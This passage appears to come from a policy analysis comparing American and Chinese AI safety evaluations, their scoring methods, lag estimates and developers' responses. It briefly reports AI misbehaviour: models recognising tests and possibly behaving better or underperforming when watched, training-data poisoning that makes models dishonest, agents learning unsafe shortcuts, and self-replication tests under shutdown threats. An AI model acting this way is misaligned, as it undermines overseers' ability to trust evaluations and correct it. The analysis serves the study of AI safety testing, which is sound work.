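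Shanghai AI Lab also tested ways to reduce the risks it had found. In one experiment, a "red team" model attacked a system while a "blue team" model repaired it over several rounds, which improved the rate of successful repairs. In another, a new training method reduced how far models' opinions shifted under persuasion by up to 62%. CAISI's reports on Chinese models have concentrated on measuring faults. Developers in either country might find experiments that also test repairs more useful.

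Other results were more worrying. A model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when 1 to 5% of its training examples were bad. The laboratory also studied agents that build up their own memories and tools as they work. Some learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. The laboratory was more reassured by tests of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Contact with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make OpenClaw's behaviour less safe. A new self-replication test examined how models behave under limited resources and repeated threats of shutdown.

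The update did not cover biology or chemistry, so the laboratory's published results on those subjects still came from its 2025 tests of models that were several generations old by late 2026. Its cyber results are more recent, but it finished those tests before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A Chinese official who relied on these reports would know little about the American models with the strongest hacking abilities.

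The laboratory makes its work fairly easy to repeat. Its website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, links to DeepSafe, a set of testing tools on GitHub that covers more than 25 datasets and includes benchmarks from the reports. An American company could use DeepSafe to check some of the results for its own models, which it cannot do with CAISI's non-public benchmarks.

The laboratory and Concordia AI have since revised the framework behind the tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) refers to a version 2.0, with red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. No public test report seems to be based on version 2.0 yet.

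### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and 11 other developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The platform gives each model a capability score, which measures what it can do, such as exploiting a software vulnerability, and a safety score, which measures things like how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI combines the two into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a low risk index, though it could not score well on Shanghai AI Laboratory's Cybench safety score.

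Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and model B scores 70 for both. Model B is not on the frontier, because A is more capable and less safe. If B scored 50 for safety, both could be on it, since A would be more capable but B would be less safe. Most of the models on the frontier in the first report were reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

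The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and found that risk had risen sharply. Over a year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This maximum can never fall, and a single risky model can raise it, so the increases show greater risk among the riskiest models but not necessarily in the average model.

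The differences between model families are more informative. Two American families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, had low risk indices in all four domains throughout. The cyber offence, biology and chemistry indices of the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, became much riskier in biology, and the loss-of-control index of Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply. With such mixed results, the Chinese organisation's ratings would be hard to read as a campaign for or against American models.

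The best score on a test of exploiting cyber vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the best score on a test of cyberattack knowledge from 68.9 to 88.0. The best Cybench score rose from 25 to 40. CAISI reported a Cybench score of 73.5% for GPT-5 that December, so the same benchmark can give quite different impressions of how capable the leading models are.

Several of the models with the strongest biology results were American. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four models that beat human experts at finding faults in biological protocols. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that beat them at planning cloning experiments, in which scientists copy pieces of DNA. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, compared with about 79 for humans.

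Safeguards had not kept up. Only 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions. In another set, only 15% refused that many, and 35% refused less than 20%. In chemistry, only 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions.

Concordia AI's platform also tested the models against 31 jailbreaking methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. CAISI had similarly found in September 2025 that a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. The tests were different and neither institution checked the other's work, but Concordia AI has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI or Anthropic, so its result helps support a finding that a Chinese reader might otherwise dismiss as American propaganda.

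American models might seem the main danger on biology capability scores alone, but the safest on jailbreak scores alone. Both scores matter, and so does how a developer releases its model. Concordia AI found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but notably less safe in biology. But as Tse and colleagues point out, attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A risk index that gives full credit for those safeguards will therefore underestimate the danger from such models. This probably favours Chinese developers, who release more of their best models openly.

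Concordia AI has continued to publish results, including a report for the first quarter of 2026, which was released on May 29 and is in the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The report's main finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement was encouraging for a formal exchange about cyber and biological misuse, although an average across developers can improve even if some make no progress.

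Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That increase is much larger than any in the first report, but some of it could come from changes to the tests, since version 2.0 may not measure risk on the same scale as the earlier version. A severalfold rise in an index also doesn't mean that an attack has become several times more likely.

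Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with Chinese developers. It wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2. An American reader may therefore want to see how Z.ai's models scored before treating the platform as neutral. The collaboration doesn't make Concordia's results wrong, and CAISI works with American developers too.

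### Chinese government bodies

The nearest official equivalent to CAISI's testing may come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT has a central role in China's AI standards and safety evaluations. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it published full results for 15 open-source coding models in November 2025, including tests of whether they would help with cyberattacks. But all 15 came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the results don't cover any American models.

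A longer CAICT report, released at the same time, suggests one reason for this choice. According to the report, foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. An institution that tests for such compliance has more reason to test products that Chinese companies make and use. The foreword to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, has a similar domestic focus, presenting the report as a guide to action for Chinese industry.

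Chinese official bodies have also warned about AI risks without publishing test results. A government white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, said that the risks of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses were "increasingly prominent". The same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organises, warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons development. Judging by the summaries in *AI Safety in China #24*, both documents concern AI in general, not American models. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI and biology. Such warnings could help in choosing subjects for a dialogue because they show what worries Chinese officials, but they don't identify specific problems that an American developer could fix.

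One possible exception is ForesightSafety Bench, a set of safety tests that seems to come from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, although the connection is uncertain. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), reports some of its results for American models. Jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude, but worked more than 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Without a jailbreak, Llama 4 Maverick refused nearly all harmful requests. Claude failed many tests of autonomous behaviour and had a strong tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. A blog is a weak source, but the jailbreak result for Claude agrees with Concordia AI's.

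Chinese officials may still have tested or criticised a particular American model in public. A warning about one would naturally come from the national cyber emergency centre (CNCERT) or the Ministry of State Security, probably in Chinese. Either could also have tested American models without publishing the results.

### How the Chinese publications differ from CAISI's

The table compares the main publishers in the two countries.

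| Publisher | Relation to government | Language | Models tested | Is nationality a theme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Government agency | English | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research institute | English | American and Chinese models together | No |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | English, at least | Models from 15 developers in China and abroad | No |
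| CAICT, coding tests | Think tank under a ministry | Chinese | Chinese models only | No |

CAISI organises its reports around a comparison between countries, most obviously in its estimates of capability lag. Shanghai AI Lab lists each model's developer, size, type and whether it is open or closed, but not its country. It draws conclusions about groups such as reasoning models, and calls AI safety "a global public good". Concordia AI likewise compares families of models, or open models with closed ones. Readers have to work out from the individual results whether American or Chinese models did better.

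Leaving out nationality makes these publications less provocative but doesn't guarantee they are fair. A tester can still influence the result by choosing which models and settings to use, as the comparison between R1-0528 and Claude 4 Sonnet shows.

The two countries' publications also differ in speed. CAISI usually examines one new model at a time and sometimes publishes within weeks of its release. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests many models together and published its two reports about seven months apart. Its reports are useful for comparing models and following general trends, but less so for an American company that has just released a model and could still change its safeguards. Concordia AI's regular updates come closer to the pace such a company would need.

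Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its reports in English and took much of its method from English-language research, which makes the reports easier for American engineers to use. Chinese evaluations also get some attention in China. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and a newspaper owned by the state news agency Xinhua both covered Concordia AI's platform. This coverage doesn't make the platform's findings official, but Chinese officials may well have seen a Chinese organisation report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were among the safest.

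Only the US government publishes official tests of the other side's models, perhaps partly because it has more need to warn its own public. American businesses can freely download Chinese open-weight models, and many already use them. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers can refuse to serve customers in China, so a Chinese agency would protect fewer domestic users by publishing a report on Claude or GPT. If American companies released more of their best models openly, the Chinese government would have a stronger reason to publish evaluations of them.

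## How far can the results be trusted and compared?

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Five months later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the smallest on record. DeepSeek had released a newer model in between, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from which tasks the testers chose, how they ran them and how they turned the answers into one number.

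### How CAISI turns answers into a score

CAISI's formula gives a model with capability θ a chance of σ(θ − δ) of solving a task of difficulty δ. Its odds, the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are therefore e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty cancels out. A given lead in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

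In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore makes its odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. It would succeed about 61% of the time on harder tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of the time on easy tasks that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The gap between the models is 51 percentage points on the hard tasks but only nine on the easy ones, so an easy benchmark can make two very different models look nearly equal.

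Each of the two scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are 11 to 18 times V4 Pro's. That is fairly precise, but the margin doesn't account for the kinds of task that CAISI left out.

The method also assumes that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. The May results fit this only loosely. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, but only about 1.3 times on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems. Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks the ratio, so both figures would fall below 14 even if the assumption were true. But a single ability seems unlikely to produce such different leads in hacking and in science. Lambert (2026) had already objected in *Reading today's open-closed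 performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have.

CAISI chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for using explicit statistical models in AI testing. Such models can estimate how hard each task is and where the variation in scores comes from. Unlike a plain average of benchmark scores, they also make their assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute them.

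### How a score becomes a number of months

CAISI's eight-month estimate of V4 Pro's lag is the time since the release of GPT-5, which had a similar score. CAISI also estimates the lag by drawing a straight line through the scores of each country's record-setting models and measuring the horizontal distance between the two lines.

Both approaches depend on how fast American models were improving at the time, and that pace has been uneven. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, and another 260 in the two to three months before GPT-5.5's. At the slower pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals almost a month in either direction.

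The estimated lag between models depends on how evaluators convert a gap in scores into time. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its capability index by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. It also found that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two estimates can differ when the leading score jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January and another scores 158 in May, just as an open model reaches 150. The open model is then eight points behind the leader, but it has reached 150 only four months after the first closed model did.

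Lag estimates also depend on release dates, and developers sometimes hold back a finished model. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests, which lengthened its apparent lag by the same amount without making the model any worse. A country whose developers tested more carefully before release would therefore appear further behind.

A four-month lag does not mean that Chinese developers will match today's best American model in four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) includes this caution about its own estimate. UK AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

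### Criticisms of the choice of tasks

A forum commenter called ollin described the obvious uncharitable reading of CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, that the US government had found American models did best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter leaned towards a kinder explanation, that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led test had reached the opposite conclusion.

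The suspicion is weaker than it looks, because secrecy can't explain most of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The comment counts both CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench as private, but CAISI described CTF-Archive as public in its July report on GLM-5.2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which isn't part of the government, withholds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This leaves PortBench as the only capability test in the May evaluation that CAISI alone controls. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on that test, but by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

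CAISI keeps some tasks private in case developers have trained on the public ones. The May results don't show that DeepSeek benefited from such training more than its American competitors did. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which is private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. If DeepSeek had relied more on memorized solutions, V4 Pro's score should have fallen further than GPT-5.4 mini's on the private tasks, but it fell slightly less. Two models and two benchmarks are too few to settle the question, especially as the benchmarks test different skills.

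CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That would prevent it from dropping a benchmark on which a Chinese model did unexpectedly well, but not from choosing benchmarks that favored American models from the start. Outsiders can't verify this commitment, but they could if CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation.

Brand and Lambert (2026) made a more detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, most of it written by Brand. He attributed the large gap to three benchmarks and thought each had a weakness. CAISI had run only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench was private, and CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

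CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, then divides each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks in V4 Pro's results, this would give CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total each, and PortBench a tenth. These three benchmarks, which Brand questioned, would together carry half the weight, while three mathematics contests would share a fifth. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody can say which subject matters most, but someone who cared less about the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 could reasonably arrive at a shorter lag.

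The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was blunter, suggesting that CAISI probably had its own political agenda. It noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI's work deserves checking because it is part of the government, but different measures can give different results even if neither tester is biased.

The cost comparison has a similar problem, because CAISI's rule for choosing American models left only GPT-5.4 mini. A stated rule is better than a free choice, but this one excludes the expensive models that would make DeepSeek look cheapest. UK AISI instead compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar results on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI found V4 Pro at most 53% cheaper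 than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a company looking for the cheapest adequate American model, but UK AISI's gives a better idea of what someone would save by switching from Claude.

### How much the test settings matter

UK AISI and CAISI don't explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in their joint assessment, up from 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month. For the earlier test, CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and switched on a feature called AutoNudge. The later test may have used a different version of the benchmark or different settings. The difference could also be due to chance, which would produce one this large about one time in 20 if the later score has the same standard error as the earlier one, 0.9 points.

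A difference of 2.6 points matters when the gaps between models are small. Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint assessment, but comparing Kimi K3's 32% with GLM-5.2's earlier score would give a lead of almost 11 points.

Small changes in wording can have larger effects. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The prompt only specifies a fixed format for the response, with an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. On the OTIS AIME contest, such a fall would lower GLM-5.2's score from 98.6% to between 89 and 94%, below the 97.1% that both Opus 4.8 and V4 Pro scored. CAISI used the prompt, which was fair to Z.ai, but a careless or hostile tester could have left it out and truthfully reported the lower score.

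Brand also objected to the simple software through which CAISI runs its agent tests, because models can do better in tools such as Claude Code, which developers use in training. His example was Bun, a program whose developers had moved it to another programming language with about a million lines of changes, although benchmark results suggested that models couldn't yet do this. CAISI says it gives every model the same software and token budget so that the results are comparable. Testers can't fully achieve both comparable conditions and the best performance from each model, since the software that suits one model best may not suit another.

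Simple software lowers every model's scores, so it widens the measured gap between American and Chinese models only if it lowers the Chinese scores more. UK AISI thinks its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Models given the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. UK AISI calculated that, at list prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts wouldn't help if V4 Pro got stuck at the same step every time, but if a cheaper model sometimes succeeds, comparing models at equal tokens understates what it can do for a given sum.

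### Unequal access

Chinese testers depend on American developers for access to closed models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have evidently found ways to test these companies' models, but a developer could cut off that access. An intermediary might also supply a different version or different settings from the official service.

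Capability scores depend on whether a model's outer filters are on during testing. CAISI tested American models with the filters off, which raises their scores, while a Chinese tester has to leave them on. The same model would probably score lower on hacking or biology in a Chinese test, making the American lead look smaller. Two honest institutes could therefore publish different results for the same American model. CAISI's result is the better estimate of what the model can do, while the Chinese result is the better estimate of what an ordinary customer can get from it.

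In safeguard tests, CAISI switches on filters for American models but adds none to Chinese ones, which widens the American advantage. It leaves them off the Chinese models to match what people get when they host an open-weight model themselves, and it acknowledges that results from Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might differ. Its scores may therefore make a Chinese developer's hosted service look less safe than it is, though they understate what an attacker with the weights could do.

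Access also affects who sees the questions. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its private tasks leave its own machines. It can test Chinese open-weight models without revealing the tasks to their developers. There is no sign that an American company has trained on CAISI's tasks, but any leak would favour American models. Chinese testers run a similar risk whenever they send new questions to a closed American model.

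CAISI's advantage lasts only as long as Chinese developers release their weights. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when UK AISI and CAISI tested the model. The testers had to estimate its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for any other model. Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes. If other Chinese companies do the same, American testers will face many of the limits that Chinese testers face now.

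### Why estimates of the gap differ

DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI instead compared its own estimate of eight months with the two months it inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark results. Using DeepSeek's stated figure reduces the gap between the two sides' estimates from six months to about two to five.

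Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The 3% figure in China Daily comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, in The Straits Times, describes the calculation. The table includes both estimates.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
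| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
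| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by The Straits Times | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | About 3% |

Most estimates of the lag in months are fairly close, considering how differently the testers work. CAISI fits its scores to individual tasks from 15 or 16 benchmarks and heavily weights cyber and software, where Chinese models are weakest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that Epoch AI's index combines about 40 whole benchmarks, so any one subject matters less. The lag can also vary within one organisation's results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly, compared with an average of four months on the index.

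UK AISI's range of four to seven months leaves out one of its worse results for China. In its simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them.

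The 3% figure is a difference in test scores. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public leaderboard of questions and puzzles, about 3% below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. This doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to close the gap, and a percentage like this depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's May results, V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 55% lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and a writer could report either result as the gap between the two models.

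The percentage also changes quickly. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figures as 9% for May and 6% for June. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65 on another leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That is a gap of 28%. Both countries had released new models since September, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so the jump from 3% to 28% doesn't show that China suddenly fell behind.

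Developers also make results harder to compare by choosing their own benchmarks. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. Both findings can be right, since a model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind it in hacking.

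The testers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart in May showed it widening, Brand found it roughly stable on Epoch AI's index, and UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025. They may disagree partly because they use different units. When an American developer releases a much stronger model, the gap in points grows immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up. After the American releases of April 2026, the gap in points could have grown while the lag in months shrank.

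The estimates from CAISI and UK AISI are the most useful for a government worried about cyberattacks, because they come from direct tests of hacking. The LiveBench figure is of very little use for judging that risk. A general index may well be the better guide for a company choosing a model for office work.

### Models that recognise a test

Trusting any of these results means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, examined this assumption for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Neo Research used a test that Anthropic developed, in which a model faces a fictional threat to its goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised that they were being tested had risen from almost zero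 to near the level of American models. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly 80%. In its reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

Evaluation awareness is likely to distort safety results more than capability results. A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have answered, and so look safer than it is. It could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, but a model that performs as well as it can will get the same hacking score whether or not it recognises the test. CAISI's estimates of capability lag are therefore probably less prone to this distortion than its findings on jailbreaks and hijacking.

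The effect on comparisons between countries is harder to judge. If American models recognise tests more often, some of their advantage on safeguards may come from behaving better during tests than in real use. If Chinese models are catching up in recognising tests, they could appear safer each year without changing how they behave with real users. This might partly explain GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking, although nobody has shown that it does. Neo Research's scenarios were also quite different from a malicious instruction hidden in an email, and a model that recognises one kind of test may miss another.

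Testers can look for evaluation awareness by reading the text that a model produces while it reasons. With an open-weight model, they can read all of it. American developers increasingly obscure this text to make their models harder to copy, which also makes it harder for Chinese testers to tell whether a model refused a request only because it detected a test.

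## Can the evaluated side use what is published?

Even if Z.ai's engineers trusted every figure in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, they would still have to decide what to change, and some findings would help them much more than others.

### A biology finding that Z.ai can't check

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI doesn't publish the questions or say how many there are or which parts of biology they cover. For its private cyber requests, it does list the activities involved, such as sabotage and evading common defences. Without a similar list for biology, Z.ai would have to search the whole subject to find what to fix.

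The engineer also wouldn't know how dangerous the answers were. CAISI scores detail by counting how many keywords from a list prepared for each question appear in the answer. An answer could include every keyword and still describe a procedure that fails in the laboratory, so CAISI's result doesn't show whether most of GLM-5.2's answers were right. If they were, Z.ai should probably deal with the problem before releasing another model, but if most were wrong, it could reasonably leave the problem for later.

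The cause of the American models' advantage is also unclear. Only they had filters on during the test, so the advantage could come from the filters, the developers' training, or both. A new filter would protect Z.ai's own service but not the copies that people run themselves, whereas the effects of better training would be built into the next model's weights. The comparison with other Chinese models is more useful because they had no filters either. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the questions than they did, which suggests that Z.ai had trained it to be more careful than its Chinese competitors' models.

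Z.ai therefore has a good reason to look into biology but very little to start from. It could write its own questions and pay biologists to check the answers, but it would be doing nearly all the work itself.

### A cyber finding that Z.ai can check

The two sides' figures can be compared directly on ExploitBench. Z.ai reports a score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 in the model card for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, while CAISI reports 21.4. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Z.ai describes pooling what a model achieved on each task across three "revisions", which would tend to raise the score, although it describes this method only for GLM-5.3.

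The card agrees more closely with the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%. Z.ai's figures are 24.4% and, apparently, 32.2%. Either the benchmark gives stable results when different testers run it, or Z.ai took its figures for the older models from someone else's published results. Either way, the Chinese developer and the two governments' testers are using nearly the same numbers.

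A score doesn't identify a fault, even if everyone accepts it. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks is more useful, because Z.ai can run the public tasks, confirm that the model complies, change its training and run them again. Z.ai would still have to decide when the model should refuse, but it needs nothing more from CAISI to start.

The table applies the same reasoning to the main findings on GLM-5.2.

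| Finding | Can Z.ai rerun the test? | What would Z.ai still need? |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 21.4% on ExploitBench | Yes | Nothing, but it could have run the test without CAISI |
| Never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks | Yes, on any of the public tasks | A way to tell attackers from defenders |
| Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | No | The subjects of the questions and a check on accuracy |
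| Resisted 31 public hijacking attacks | Partly, because the attacks are public but the simulated office is not | The list of attacks |
| Resisted tailored hijacking attacks less well than closed American models | No | The attacks that worked |

### Signs that developers have used the findings

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after CAISI published its report. The new model card includes results on three cyber benchmarks, whereas Z.ai had published none for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, citing the model's cyber ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

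Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

All this is consistent with Z.ai having read CAISI's report and acted on it, but there are other explanations. The model card doesn't mention CAISI. It says the model's cyber capability developed faster than Z.ai expected, which would be reason enough for caution, and Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos models over similar concerns. High cyber scores are also good advertising. The card gives no results for refusals, jailbreaks or biology, so readers can't tell whether GLM-5.3 handles sensitive biological questions more carefully than GLM-5.2.

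The evidence on whether GLM-5.3 refuses more cyber requests than GLM-5.2 is mixed. It refused none in Irregular's tests, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, so the weakness that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 may well remain. But a user on Hugging Face, where Z.ai posts its weights, complained in the thread *More refusals than 5.2* that the new model refused more often, and in exactly the same language as Claude. If the user is right, some of the extra caution may have come from training on Claude's answers, not from CAISI's evaluation.

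GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is not much better evidence of an effect. CAISI had reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, but Z.ai did not make those models, and CAISI had changed the test by 2026. The comparison between the companies even counts against an effect. GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in the 2026 test, which seem to have included V4 from DeepSeek, the company that CAISI had warned.

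CAISI could still find out more, because the older DeepSeek weights remain available. It could run its current hijacking test on both V3.1 and V4 Pro, then compare DeepSeek's improvement with that of Chinese companies it did not evaluate in 2025, over the same period. A larger improvement at DeepSeek would be some evidence that the report helped.

Developers' public statements offer little help. Z.ai doesn't appear to have replied publicly to CAISI. It also did not respond when Axios asked about GLM-5.2 for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), or when Reuters asked about Irregular's tests. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not respond to questions for Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, although Z.ai had said after a security incident that it welcomed scrutiny. Since these companies did not answer journalists either, it is hard to infer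 much from the lack of a reply to CAISI.

There is also little evidence that Americans have used Chinese tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, described Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study in some detail in his newsletter, Import AI, and noted that its findings "rhyme" with those of Western laboratories. But findings that match what a developer already believes give it little reason to change a model.

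OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reacted more sharply to GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, he linked to its launch page and warned that open-weight models with such cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was using Z.ai's results about its own model to judge a danger from outside. In neither case did an American developer repair a model because of a Chinese test.

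### What the developer already knew

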